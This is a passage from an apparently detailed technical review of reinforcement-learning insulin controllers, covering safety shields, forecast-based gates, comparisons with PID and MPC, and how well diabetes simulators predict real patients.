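| 60 to just under 80 mg/dL | Makes no forecast check |
| 80 mg/dL or above | Forecasts the policy's most likely boluses, each paired with every meal option, and penalises those with a forecast below 80 or above an upper limit |

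Kwon and colleagues turned off the forecast between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors there made the shield call for carbohydrate repeatedly.

In the example, the shield penalises the 1.2-unit bolus because the two-hour glucose forecast is 79 mg/dL. A 1.1-unit bolus gives a forecast of 82 and passes the check, but it would bring glucose down to 59 mg/dL after three hours and 46 after four. The shield misses this drop because its forecast, though exactly right here, covers only the first two hours.

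Shielding usually improved control in the simulations. In type 1 diabetes, the paper reports an average gain of about 6 percentage points of time in range, but this matches the average for only the six algorithms that improved, and the average for all eight is 4.5 points. In simulated type 2 diabetes with a pump, the gain was 13.5 points for CPO and 14.2 for PPO with a multiplier. Without a pump, the gains were mostly smaller, and the shield made glucose more variable for three algorithms.

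The shield also increased the time for a test run from between 2 and 11 seconds to between 84 and 434 seconds. This slowdown is probably acceptable on a server with five minutes between decisions, but a pump has much less computing power.

### Why fixed rules often made control worse

Averaging the eight algorithms in simulated type 1 diabetes gives the following results.

| Simulated type 1 average | No shield | Fixed rules | Forecasting shield |
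|---|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 73.3% | 70.5% | 77.9% |
| Risk index | 7.6 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Low-glucose events | 11.4% | 2.9% | 7.1% |
| High-glucose events | 6.8% | 15.4% | 6.2% |

The fixed rules worsened the risk index for every algorithm in these simulated patients. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to swings in glucose. When glucose is above 250 mg/dL, the rules force a correction dose of insulin, which can cause hypoglycaemia. The rules then call for carbohydrate, which raises glucose again. The simulator also lets a hypoglycaemic patient eat again without the usual one-hour wait, so the rules could call for another 15 g of carbohydrate before the first had taken effect.

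The fixed rules prevented far more glucose lows than the forecasting shield. Clinicians whose priority is preventing lows might prefer the rules, even with less time in range. The risk index understates this advantage because it penalises a glucose reading of 250 mg/dL as heavily as one of 50.

The result is also weak evidence about low-glucose suspend in real pumps. Kwon and colleagues modelled their rules partly on that feature, but a real pump that suspends insulin doesn't force corrections or give the patient food.

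Some of the shield's benefit may come from a fixed rule rather than from forecasting. The rule discourages all but the two smallest bolus options when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The study didn't test this rule alone, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

### What the shield's theorem guarantees

Kwon and colleagues also prove a safety guarantee. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast is never more than ε above true glucose at any time before it ends. If a permitted dose has a forecast of at least 70 + ε throughout, then

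true glucose ≥ forecast − ε ≥ (70 + ε) − ε = 70 mg/dL.

With ε at 10, this gives the shield's threshold of 80. The algebra is correct, but most of the difficulty is in the assumption.

Kwon and colleagues set the safety margin at 10 mg/dL, about twice the forecaster's typical error of 4.4. But the theorem holds only with a limit on the worst error in each forecast, which a typical error doesn't provide. The paper also reports average errors for simulated type 1 patients of 13 for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. If these figures are in mg/dL, as the paper's definitions suggest, all three exceed the safety margin.

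The researchers also trained the forecaster on the same simulator they used to test the shield. Real people would introduce errors absent from both the training data and the test. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate the forecasts.

The shield doesn't strictly enforce its own decisions either. It multiplies the probability of a flagged dose by e^β, with β at −5, −10 or −15, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives a flagged bolus a 90% probability and no bolus 10%. With β at −5, the flagged bolus keeps a probability of

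(0.9 × 0.0067) / (0.9 × 0.0067 + 0.1) = 5.7%.

The program could still choose it about once in 18 such decisions. With β at −10, the chance falls to about 1 in 2,500.

The shield also stops favouring a suitable correction over an overdose when glucose is already above the upper limit. As the paper defines the check, a dose fails if glucose exceeds that limit at any time from the present onwards. At 220 mg/dL, every screened dose fails and gets the same penalty, because no insulin can lower glucose immediately. Doses too unlikely to be screened get no forecast penalty.

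The guarantee doesn't apply when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because the shield makes no forecasts in that range. If glucose is at 75 and falling, only the fixed rule against larger boluses still applies. The simulator rejects boluses when glucose is below 70, but a real pump would need its own rule to do this.

The theorem also covers only one decision at a time. A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of failure, at least one would fail on 25% of days. The actual figure could be much lower, because real failures would tend to cluster and many decisions involve no bolus, but the theorem doesn't rule out 25%.

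### Choosing a dose by its forecast

The guarantee has another weakness. The assumed limit on forecast error applies to a dose picked without looking at its forecast, but the shield uses the forecasts to choose among doses. A dose that passes the check is therefore more likely than average to have a forecast that is too high.

Suppose ten possible doses would all bring glucose down to 65 mg/dL. To pass at 80, a forecast has to be at least 15 too high. If each forecast has an independent 5% chance of being that wrong, the chance that at least one dose passes is

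1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

The shield then favours a dose that passed, so the risk of a low is close to 40% instead of 5% if the forecast errors are independent. The risk would stay at 5% if the errors were identical. Because the ten forecasts come from one model and one patient history, their errors would tend to rise and fall together, so the true risk is probably between 5% and 40%.

The theorem's wording is too strong even for one dose. The assumption puts a limit of α on the chance that a dose both passes and causes a low, but it doesn't limit the share of passed doses that cause lows. If a bad policy proposes 1,000 doses that would each cause a low and 50 pass, all 50 cause lows even though only 5% of the proposals got through.

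A stronger guarantee would limit the error for all the candidate doses at once. One way to do this is to divide the allowed failure rate among them, so that ten candidates at 0.5% each have a combined failure rate of at most 5%. That requires a wider margin, so the shield would also reject more safe doses.

### A gate that allows for uncertainty

A conformal gate sets its margin from the forecaster's past errors instead of using a fixed margin. Researchers compare old forecasts with actual glucose readings and find, for example, that 95% were no more than 18 mg/dL too high. The gate then subtracts 18 mg/dL from each new forecast before checking it. If new errors resemble the old ones, the adjusted forecast will be at or below the actual glucose about 95% of the time. The errors can differ for a new patient or during an illness, and the 95% rate may then not hold.

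*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) describes a controller called TSODE that uses such a gate. Every three minutes, its policy chooses a bolus between 0 and 3 units based on the current glucose level and trend. TSODE adds insulin for scheduled or predicted meals, and a neural network then forecasts glucose for the next 30 minutes.

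The gate checks a weighted average of the forecast, W, and its slope, S. A dose passes if

Pr(W ≥ L and S ≥ −γ) ≥ 1 − α,

where L is the lowest acceptable average and γ the fastest acceptable fall. If the dose fails, the program repeatedly halves the search range to find the largest dose that passes. If 1.2 units failed, it would try 0.6, then 0.9 or 0.3, and so on. Fixed rules then limit insulin on board and late-night doses.

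This search uses up the safety margin. If the glucose forecast is too high, the program finds a larger dose that still appears safe, and the patient receives extra insulin.

The 30-minute forecast is also too short to show the insulin's effect. In the example, the 1.2-unit bolus lowers glucose by less than 5 mg/dL in the first hour, so the forecasts with and without it are almost identical at 30 minutes, with glucose falling by about 0.6 mg/dL a minute in both. The slope test therefore allows the whole bolus if γ is 1 and rejects even a dose of zero if γ is 0.5. The insulin-on-board limit would have to block the overdose. The program also skips the gate when glucose is high and rising, which is when the policy is likely to propose its largest doses.

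Liu, Zhang and Zhou ran each simulated adult for 30 days of preparation and 14 days of testing, with meals at the same times every day.

| Mean in simulated adults | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Mean glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSODE | 83.8% | 8.8% | 124 mg/dL |
| PID | 77.6% | 21.8% | 99 mg/dL |
| MPC combined with learning | 75.9% | 23.1% | 101 mg/dL |
| Fixed meal boluses | 15.0% | 0.0% | 212 mg/dL |

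TSODE's simulated patients spent just over two hours a day below 70 mg/dL, more than double the target of 4% of the day. The paper nevertheless calls the control safe. Its abstract gives 87.9% of time in range, but its results give 83.8%. The mean covers ten adults according to the results table, but six according to the text.

The comparison controllers were weak. The PID controller's target was about 120 mg/dL, but glucose averaged 99 mg/dL in the simulated adults, which suggests that the controller was set to give too much insulin. In the offline-learning study described earlier, glucose was below 70 mg/dL only 0.4% of the time with a PID controller tuned for each simulated patient. Beating the weaker PID controller doesn't show that the gate works, and the study didn't test TSODE without the gate.

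The researchers also trained TSODE on two simulated adults and tested it on a third, who spent 88.9% of the time in range and 3.8% below 70 mg/dL. They compared this with PID figures of 75.1% and 24.8%, but according to their table, those figures belong to a different simulated adult. For the adult they tested, PID achieved 89.3% in range and 10.0% below 70 mg/dL, so TSODE reduced time below 70 mg/dL but didn't increase time in range.

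### Insulin already delivered

Like the controller, a safety layer that controls only insulin can't undo a dose. It can only withhold basal insulin afterwards. Alarms can help, but Vettoretti and Facchinetti note that people often sleep through them.

The shield from Kwon and colleagues can also recommend carbohydrate. In their main tests, simulated patients always followed these recommendations, so some of the shield's benefit may not carry over to a pump that gives only insulin. When the simulated patients followed only half of the recommendations, shielded CPO's time in range across all diabetes types fell from 83.4% to 80.8%.

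The example person needs one unit of insulin for every 10 g of carbohydrate, so eating 15 g would offset 1.5 units and raise glucose by about 75 mg/dL. If the pump wrongly gave 5 units when glucose was 160 mg/dL, glucose would eventually fall 250 mg/dL further than it would on basal insulin alone. Stopping basal insulin for two hours would offset 100 mg/dL of that fall, but most of the effect would come only after several hours. To stay above 70 mg/dL, the person would also have to eat at least 12 g of carbohydrate, and probably more at first, because stopping basal insulin would make little difference in the first hour.

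## Do learned controllers beat PID and MPC in simulation?

In most published simulations, the learned controller keeps glucose in range for somewhat more of the time than the PID or MPC controller in the same study, often by only a few percentage points. Few of the studies include MPC, and many of the conventional controllers lacked protections that commercial pumps have had for years.

### The main results

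*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) is an early comparison that later studies often cite. The researchers trained a soft actor-critic policy for each of simglucose's 30 simulated patients. Each policy received the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses. The number, size and timing of meals varied from day to day. The researchers also tuned the PID controller's target and gains for each patient. They compared the two approaches first without meal announcements, then with the same meal-bolus calculator added to both.

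*Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* compared a baseline, a published zone MPC controller, with a soft actor-critic policy and a hybrid of the two in 10 simulated adults. In one test, the meals averaged 45, 60 and 60 g of carbohydrate and varied in size and timing. In another, they were 85, 100 and 100 g, larger than any used to train the policy.

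*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) combines PPO with a simple form of MPC. As in G2P2C, the program simulates possible half-hour futures and the policy learns from the best one, but the hybrid first discards any that look unsafe. If none is safe, a correction rule from Zhao's controller adjusts the dose. Huang and colleagues trained one policy for each of 10 adults and 10 children in simglucose, without meal announcements. They compared it with a basal-bolus rule that received the carbohydrate amount 20 minutes before each meal, so their study doesn't show whether the hybrid beats PID or conventional MPC.

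The table gives medians for the comparison with PID and means for the others.

| Simulated comparison | Meals | In range: conventional | In range: learned | Below 70 mg/dL: conventional | Below 70 mg/dL: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID and soft actor-critic, 30 patients | Unannounced | 71.7% | 72.7% | 1.98% | 0.73% |
| PID and soft actor-critic, 30 patients | Announced | 76.5% | 77.1% | 3.23% | 0.00% |
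| Zone MPC and soft actor-critic, 10 adults | Varied, unannounced | 77.0% | 82.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Zone MPC and soft actor-critic, 10 adults | Varied, announced | 92.4% | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Zone MPC and soft actor-critic, 10 adults | Large, unannounced | 57.8% | 60.3% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Zone MPC and soft actor-critic, 10 adults | Large, announced | 80.5% | 82.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Basal-bolus rule and Huang's hybrid, 10 adults | Announced to the rule only | 69.9% | 72.5% | 0.95% | 1.62% |
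| Basal-bolus rule and Huang's hybrid, 10 children | Announced to the rule only | 66.5% | 55.2% | 7.95% | 3.21% |

Without meal announcements, replacing PID with the soft actor-critic policy added one percentage point of simulated time in range, or 14 minutes a day. Announcing meals helped much more, adding 4.9 points with PID and 4.4 with the policy. A policy trained with access to all 13 of the simulator's internal quantities, including the food still in the gut, reached 78.8% time in range, with glucose above 180 mg/dL about 21% of the time. Missing information therefore explains only a small part of the time out of range.

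The policy's main advantage over PID was fewer lows, especially in the worst runs. In the worst quarter of runs, glucose was below 70 mg/dL more than 5.5% of the time with PID and more than 1.8% of the time with the policy. When simulated patients received meal boluses under both controllers, the policy almost eliminated lows, but patients spent about 52 more minutes a day above 180 mg/dL than with PID.

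The paper's abstract reports that the policy with meal boluses reduced median risk in the simulated patients by nearly half compared with a basal-bolus rule, from 8.34 to 4.24. The policy without meal announcements reduced it by 27% compared with PID, from 8.86 to 6.50.

With ordinary meals, the learned policy achieved four to six percentage points more simulated time in range than zone MPC and caused no extra lows. With large meals, the gain shrank to about two and a half points and lows increased slightly. The gain wasn't statistically significant when the large meals were unannounced.

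Huang's hybrid achieved 2.7 percentage points more time in range than the basal-bolus rule in simulated adults, without meal information. But the paper's figures for adults contain errors as large as this difference. The percentages for its five non-overlapping glucose ranges should add up to 100%, but they add up to 103.5% for the basal-bolus rule and 98.0% for the hybrid. In simulated children, the rule had 11 points more time in range than the hybrid, but more than twice as much time below 70 mg/dL.

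The safety limiter had little visible effect on low blood glucose. Simulated adults spent 1.62% of the time below 70 mg/dL with the hybrid and 1.43% with PPO alone. For simulated children, the figures were 3.21% and 3.51%. The limiter's half-hour forecast may be too short, like TSODE's.

Huang and colleagues also tested the hybrid on one simulated adult who ate random snacks. They report that it reduced time below range from 26.17% to 20.56%. These figures are almost certainly for time above range, since each one and the corresponding time in range add up to more than 99% of the day.

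### Results that are harder to compare

Viroonluecha and colleagues trained PPO policies for the same 30 simulated patients in simglucose, also without meal announcements. Their policies receive only the latest glucose reading, but they wait longer between decisions, for example 45 minutes in adults and 15 in children. The longer wait gives each dose time to act before the next reading, which makes its effect easier for the policy to learn. But if an adult starts eating just after a decision, the policy can't respond for 45 minutes.

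The learned policies achieved about 73% time in range in simulation, close to the 2020 result. The study found that this was more than with PID, but it shows the PID results only in plots. In 20 ten-day tests per patient, the learned policies kept glucose between 50 and 400 mg/dL.

*Evaluating Deep Q-Learning Algorithms for Controlling Blood Glucose* (Tejedor, Hjerde and colleagues, 2023) compared eight forms of Q-learning with a fixed basal rate on a single patient simulated with Hovorka's model. The fixed rate was already optimal for that patient. Every controller had the same meal boluses, based on carbohydrate estimates that were off by up to 30%. The best algorithm kept glucose in range for 97.0% of simulated time, compared with 95.4% for the fixed rate.

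This difference is weak evidence, because the researchers averaged glucose across 100 runs before calculating time in range. If glucose at 3 a.m. is 50 mg/dL in half the runs and 150 in the other half, the average is 100 and counts as in range. The reported 0% of time below range therefore doesn't rule out lows in individual runs. The 1.6-point gain also amounts to only 35 minutes of a single 36-hour curve.

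The algorithms' ranking changed when Tejedor and colleagues offered five basal rates instead of three. Under the algorithm that had done best with three, the averaged glucose curve was now below 70 mg/dL 5.8% of the time. In another test, they skipped 10% of meal boluses at random. One algorithm's glucose results were identical to those of the fixed basal rate, so it had probably learned to always give that rate.

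In *Bootstrapping Personalized Insulin Therapy via Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2026), Basu, Kondrup and colleagues train a glucose forecaster on one simulated patient, then adapt it to a new patient who responds similarly to insulin. Forecasts of the next 45 minutes supplement the new patient's own data, so the policy learns faster. Starting from the first patient's forecaster helped little when the two patients responded differently to insulin.

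The study compared the policy with PID in one simulated adult, one adolescent and one child. Each run ended when glucose left the range of 70 to 200 mg/dL, and "time in range" meant time between 100 and 150 mg/dL.

| Mean over 100 simulated runs | Length of run: PID | Length of run: learned | Share of run at 100–150 mg/dL: PID | Share of run at 100–150 mg/dL: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3.5 hours | 6.8 hours | 50% | 52% |
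| Adolescent | 3.0 hours | 5.8 hours | 44% | 46% |
| Child | 2.5 hours | 6.8 hours | 45% | 51% |

The paper reports that the policy roughly doubled the time between 100 and 150 mg/dL, or better, in all three patients. Most of the increase came from longer runs, as the table shows by dividing this time by run length. Staying between 70 and 200 mg/dL for longer is an improvement, but the results don't distinguish runs that ended at 201 mg/dL after a meal from runs that ended with a low. Even the learned policy usually left the range within a day, and the study doesn't show how well it would have recovered.

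### Were the conventional controllers good enough?

The TSODE study by Liu and colleagues had a weak PID baseline. Its simulated adults spent 21.8% of the time below 70 mg/dL with PID, compared with 1.58% for people who used Control-IQ at home. Part of the gap may be because people eat sugar when their glucose is low and these simulated patients did not. But the 2020 simulations also gave no sugar for lows, and the median time below 70 mg/dL with individually tuned PID was only 1.98%.

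The most important check is whether the baseline controller was tuned to each patient, because most learned policies are trained and tested on the same patient. The 2020 study tuned PID for each simulated patient, as did Basu and colleagues. But Basu's basal-bolus rule used the settings of the patient the forecaster came from, not the test patient. The zone MPC study trained its main policies on individual patients, but its description of the MPC baseline doesn't mention individual tuning. Some of the policy's advantage of four to six points could therefore come from personalisation, which is also possible with MPC.

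Viroonluecha and colleagues reused the PID gains from the 2020 study. Those gains were for five-minute steps, but their own simulation used three-minute steps, which make the sum of past errors grow about 1.7 times as fast. If they didn't rescale the gains, PID would tend to give too much insulin after meals, which might explain why many of their simulated patients had long periods of low glucose with PID.

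Another problem with the PID formula published in both studies is that its derivative term uses the size of the change in glucose without its sign, so with a positive gain it adds insulin when glucose is falling. In the earlier worked example, where glucose was 160 mg/dL and falling by 1 mg/dL a minute, the normal derivative term was −1.2 units an hour and the controller gave 2.5 units an hour in total. With the published formula, the term would be +1.2 and the total 4.9. This may be an error in the notation rather than in the software, but anyone who reproduces the baseline from the papers would build a dangerous controller.

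Only one PID baseline in these studies, one of Viroonluecha's, had insulin feedback, and it used the same feedback strength for every patient. According to the published formula, it multiplied the PID dose by 1.5 and then subtracted an amount based only on the previous dose. Insulin stacking comes from several earlier doses, so this version would provide little protection against it unless the software also counted those.

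None of the studies describes adding low-glucose suspend to PID. This matters most for the 2020 comparison, where fewer lows were the policy's main advantage. Suspending insulin would probably have reduced that advantage while causing some extra high glucose.

In some comparisons, the controllers also receive different meal information. The 2020 study matched it carefully, but Basu's policy receives the amount of carbohydrate eaten and the PID controller, as described, does not. In the offline study by Emerson and colleagues, the policy also received carbohydrate information that PID lacked. In Zhao's comparison, only the PID controller received carbohydrate amounts, and the learned controller still did better in simulation despite this disadvantage.

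In the comparison with zone MPC, it is unclear whether the policy still received the carbohydrate amount when meals were unannounced. The paper lists carbohydrate intake among the policy's inputs and describes an unannounced meal as one without a bolus. If the policy did receive the amount, the gain of 5.8 points would partly reflect extra information.

Nearly all the policies in these studies were tested on the same simulated patients they had trained on. In Kwon's experiments, time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points when policies moved to new simulated patients, which is more than any improvement in the first table. PID gains tuned for one person would also suit another less well, so a fair comparison has to test both controllers on new patients.

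Learned controllers can also perform poorly for their type. Huang and colleagues' soft actor-critic policy kept one simulated patient's glucose in range only 34.6% of the time, while the same method had a median of 72.7% in the 2020 study. The patients, meals and rewards differed, but such a large gap suggests that the details of training matter at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

### The case for learning

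A reinforcement learning controller can learn to dose from experience, without an engineer writing a model of the patient for it. This is useful because glucose responds to insulin in nonlinear ways that the simpler models in MPC miss. But a policy trained in simglucose still depends on a hand-built model, because the simulator is one. The case for learned controllers is stronger when they learn from people's own records.

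Learned controllers can also exploit a patient's habits. The 2020 study gave one simulated adult the same meals every day at increasingly regular times. As the standard deviation of meal times fell from ten hours to six minutes, median risk fell by 24% with the learned policy and by 12% with PID. An MPC controller could also use a forecast of usual meals, but someone would have to build that forecast in. With either controller, relying on habit is risky when the person skips a meal.

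PID and MPC can both run without meal announcements, so a learned controller has an advantage only if it handles unannounced meals better. There is some evidence that it does. In the 2020 simulations, insulin delivery peaked about 30 minutes after a meal with the learned policy and about 60 minutes with PID. Giving insulin earlier leaves less of it to act after the meal has been absorbed.

### The case for MPC

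MPC plans doses within explicit limits on insulin or on the predicted risk of low blood glucose. A cap on a learned policy's output can block a large dose, but the policy won't adjust its later doses sensibly unless it was trained with the cap.

Engineers can also inspect an MPC controller's forecasts. If the controller gives too much insulin after lunch, they can check whether it overestimated the food left to absorb or underestimated the insulin on board. A policy network normally outputs only a dose, so finding the cause of an error is harder.

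Testing MPC also takes much less computing. Viroonluecha and colleagues needed seven to ten days of computing to train a policy for one simulated patient, while researchers can test MPC on thousands of simulated patients. Their paper cites a review of 23 reinforcement learning studies with simulated patients. Only three of those studies used more than 30 patients, and ten used just one. MPC also has results from human trials, including the trial in which it outperformed PID.

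### Why combining them may work better

A hybrid can use the learned policy in familiar situations and rely more on MPC elsewhere. The zone MPC study does this by training several related policies and checking how much their doses agree. If P is their average dose, M is the MPC dose, and vP and vM are the variances that represent uncertainty about each, the hybrid gives

dose = (P · vM + M · vP) / (vM + vP).

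Suppose, with invented numbers, that MPC recommends 1.0 unit an hour with a variance of 0.25, and the policies recommend an average of 2.0. If they nearly agree and their variance is 0.06, the dose is

(2.0 × 0.25 + 1.0 × 0.06) / (0.25 + 0.06) = 1.8 units an hour.

If they disagree and their variance is 1.0, the dose falls to 1.2, much closer to the MPC recommendation.

The benefit was clearest when the learned policy had little data. The researchers trained policies on a group of simulated patients, adapted them to new patients with about six days of data, and tested them with large, unannounced meals.

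| Simulated adults, large unannounced meals | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Zone MPC | 57.8% | 0.1% |
| Adapted policy alone | 51.5% | 10.3% |
| Adapted policy combined with MPC | 59.1% | 0.1% |

Most of the adapted policy's lows were serious, with glucose below 54 mg/dL 9.0% of the time. The hybrid avoided almost all of them and still had slightly more time in range than MPC. With full training on each patient, the hybrid reached 62.0% time in range in the same test, with no time below 70 mg/dL.

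The policies could agree and still be wrong, because they learn from the same simulator and an error in its equations could lead all of them to the same overdose. The hybrid also uses a fixed variance for MPC, so it could give MPC too much weight after an unannounced meal, when the MPC forecast is less reliable. A hybrid isn't necessarily safer, since adding forecasts and a limiter to PPO didn't reduce lows in Huang's tests on simulated adults.

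### What a fair comparison would specify

A fair comparison would specify at least the following:

- A strong conventional controller, such as PID with insulin feedback or a published MPC design, with the same low-glucose suspend and insulin limits on both sides.
- The same patient data for tuning PID or MPC as for training the policy, and the same objective.
- The same information about meals and past insulin, with separate tests for announced and unannounced meals.
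- New simulated patients for the final test, along with unfamiliar meals, missed boluses and days when insulin works differently.
- Results for each patient, including time below 54 mg/dL and failed runs, from several independent training runs.

Researchers should also compare controllers' time in range when time spent in low glucose is equal. Raising a controller's glucose target usually reduces lows and increases highs, so two controllers can differ just because their designers chose different targets. If simulated patients spent 1% of the time below 70 mg/dL with either controller, a difference in time in range would be much easier to interpret.

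None of these studies meets all of these conditions. The zone MPC study comes closest for MPC, with a published controller, announced and unannounced meals, and meal sizes absent from the policy's training. Its main gaps are unclear tuning and meal information, and no test on new patients without adaptation. For PID, the 2020 study comes closest because it tuned the controller individually and matched the meal information. It would still need to add insulin feedback and low-glucose suspend, and test on new patients, to show whether the policy's advantage remains.

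## How well do simulated patients predict real ones?

Even a fair comparison in simulation can mislead if the simulated patients respond to insulin differently from real people. In the few direct tests against clinical data, simulation reproduced average and high glucose fairly well but was less reliable for low glucose. Researchers made most of these comparisons after they had the human results.

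### Matching glucose curves from a trial

Closed-loop trials had shown much more hypoglycaemia in people than the 2008 version of the UVA/Padova simulator produced. The developers responded with the 2013 version, which makes insulin act more strongly at low glucose and adds glucagon. Dalla Man and colleagues checked the stronger insulin action on data from 32 people with type 1 diabetes in whom researchers had deliberately lowered glucose to 50 mg/dL. They fitted a simplified model to the readings before glucose reached 60 mg/dL and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were too low, as expected, because the simplified model had no glucagon or other defence against falling glucose, but an error in the expected direction only weakly supports the change to insulin action.

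*The University of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014) tested both versions of the simulator against a clinical trial. The trial's 24 adults each spent two 22-hour stays in hospital, one with their usual pump treatment and one with a closed loop. Each stay included a dinner of about 71 g of carbohydrate and a breakfast of about 53 g, so the trial produced 96 glucose curves.

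For each curve, the researchers gave the same carbohydrate and insulin to 100 simulated adults and kept the one whose glucose matched best. Visentin, whose thesis describes the method in full, scored each match as

fit = 1 − √[Σ(real − simulated)² / Σ(real − average real)²].

A perfect match scores 1, and a flat line at the person's average glucose scores 0.

| 96 curves after meals | Real adults | Best matches, 2013 version | Best matches, 2008 version |
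|---|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose | 157 mg/dL | 157 mg/dL | 156 mg/dL |
| Time above 180 mg/dL | 33.9% | 33.4% | 32.7% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 4.0% | 6.2% | 2.5% |
| Low-glucose episodes | 37 | 32 | 19 |

Both versions reproduced the real adults' mean glucose and time above range almost exactly. But the 2008 version had about half as many lows as the real adults. The 2013 version had slightly fewer lows than the real adults but spent one and a half times as long below 70 mg/dL, so its lows lasted too long. For both versions, the difference from the real adults in time below range was statistically significant.

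The 2008 result matters most for reinforcement learning, because simglucose implements that version. It leaves out both glucagon and the stronger insulin action, and in these adults the net effect was too little simulated hypoglycaemia. A policy's time below range in simglucose may therefore be too low, by an amount that will differ between controllers and patients.

The matching method also makes the simulator look better than it would in a real prediction. Choosing the best of 100 simulated adults after seeing the real curve shows that the cohort contains someone with a similar response, but not that anyone could have picked that adult beforehand. The carbohydrate ratios of the matched pairs differed by 67% on average. Visentin argues that many of the real ratios were poorly set. For example, one person had a low with a ratio of 7 g per unit and would have avoided it with the matched patient's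 15 g.

No single simulated adult could match the same real person's glucose levels after both dinner and breakfast. A policy trained on one fixed simulated patient may therefore work well for someone in the evening but not in the morning.

### From one meal to a whole day

Visentin next fitted the 2013 model to 141 day-long glucose records from 47 adults with type 1 diabetes. The fit was unsatisfactory when insulin sensitivity stayed constant. When sensitivity and food absorption could change between meals, the model accounted for an average of 96% of the variation in glucose.

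This was still a fit to known results rather than a prediction. The model was also given each person's measured blood insulin, so the test did not cover the absorption of insulin from under the skin. Visentin left out the period after exercise because the simulator could not represent it. In *One-Day Bayesian Cloning of Type 1 Diabetes Subjects* (2016), Visentin, Dalla Man and Cobelli found no consistent daily pattern of insulin sensitivity across people and left changes over weeks and months to later work.

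The original model came from people who ate a test meal containing Jell-O, with rapidly absorbed carbohydrate. According to the fitted values, the 47 adults absorbed breakfast about as fast, but their stomachs emptied more slowly at lunch and dinner. A policy trained on the simulator's fast meals could give insulin too early for a slower dinner, causing low glucose first and high glucose later.

Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) report that the 2017 version, with its daily patterns of insulin sensitivity, reproduces both the within-day variation seen in clinical data and the rise in glucose at night. Visentin's earlier test of the daily patterns used 100 simulated adults to repeat the identical meals of 20 real people.

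| Mean after a 50 g meal | Real breakfast | Simulated breakfast | Real dinner | Simulated dinner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rise in glucose | 136 mg/dL | 109 mg/dL | 125 mg/dL | 81 mg/dL |
| Time to peak | 81 minutes | 125 minutes | 68 minutes | 94 minutes |

The simulation correctly gave the largest rise at breakfast, but its peaks were too low and came 26 to 44 minutes too late. Visentin found no significant difference between simulation and data, but the statistical test compared only how the meals differed from one another, not whether the peaks were the right height. The same 20 people had also supplied the daily patterns, so this wasn't an independent check.

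Visentin suggests that the mismatch arises because the real participants needed more insulin, on average one unit for every 8.6 g of carbohydrate, compared with one for every 15.9 g in the simulated adults. Whatever the cause, the late, low peaks in simulation make unannounced meals easier to handle. A controller that takes half an hour to recognise a meal has much more time left before a simulated peak than before a real one.

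### Predicting the result of a trial

A stronger test is to simulate a trial and compare the results with those in people. The head-to-head trial of MPC and PID was a rough version of this test, and the simulator did not predict that MPC would do better in people.

*Validation of the UVA Simulation Replay Methodology Using Clinical Data* (2024) tried to reproduce a randomised trial in which people used both a hybrid and a fully closed-loop system. The researchers used each person's data from one system to build a personal simulator, then simulated that person on the other system. They did this in both directions, for 64 combinations of person and system.

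| Mean time in range | Real people | Simulated from their data on the other system |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid closed loop | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| Fully closed loop | 77.4% | 76.6% |

The simulations predicted the averages to within one percentage point, including how much worse the results were without meal announcements. Time above range and the separate risk indices for low and high glucose also passed an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is too small to matter clinically. Time below range failed the test, so the researchers couldn't show that the simulated figure was close enough to the real one, though it may have been.

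This is good evidence that simulation can predict how a change of controller will affect average time in range. It is weaker evidence about individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The researchers also had the trial's results before they ran the simulations.

The simulator's developers don't treat good simulated performance as a guarantee of good performance in people. Kovatchev, one of the developers, considers simulation useful for testing a controller's stability, trying extreme situations and ruling out poor designs. Simulation therefore gives better grounds for rejecting a controller than for trusting one.

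### What the simulators leave out

The comparisons above took place mostly in hospital, with known meals and working equipment. Daily life includes events that the common research simulators omit or simplify.

| Omitted or simplified | What happens in people | Likely dosing error |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Insulin usually acts more strongly, sometimes for hours afterwards | Too much insulin |
| Illness and stress | Insulin usually acts more weakly | Too little insulin |
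| Day-to-day changes in sensitivity | The same dose has different effects on different days | Too much or too little |
| Fat and protein in meals | Glucose rises later and stays high longer | Too much insulin early, too little later |
| Failed infusion set | Some or all of the insulin never enters the body | Too little insulin, while the controller counts the lost doses as insulin on board |
| Pressure on the sensor | The reading drops, then climbs when the pressure ends | Insulin withheld, then given for a rise that isn't real |
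| Missed or wrong meal entries | The meal bolus is absent or the wrong size | Too little after a missed entry, too much after an overestimate |

Exercise is the best-known gap. *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients* used a different simulator because UVA/Padova doesn't model the effect of physical activity on glucose. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* describes the 2017 version of UVA/Padova as rigid in modelling exercise and limited in handling fat and protein.

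People also change their behaviour around exercise. *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* includes a participant who took no bolus for the meal before 41 minutes of hard exercise, probably because the exercise was planned. A policy trained without exercise would give the usual meal bolus, and the exercise would then strengthen the insulin's effect.

Simglucose doesn't simulate failed infusion sets. The insulin always reaches the patient, so high glucose always responds to a larger dose. A policy trained there gets no examples of glucose staying high because the insulin isn't arriving. If the tubing is blocked, a larger dose won't help and the person needs a new infusion set, as happened repeatedly in the Control-IQ trial.

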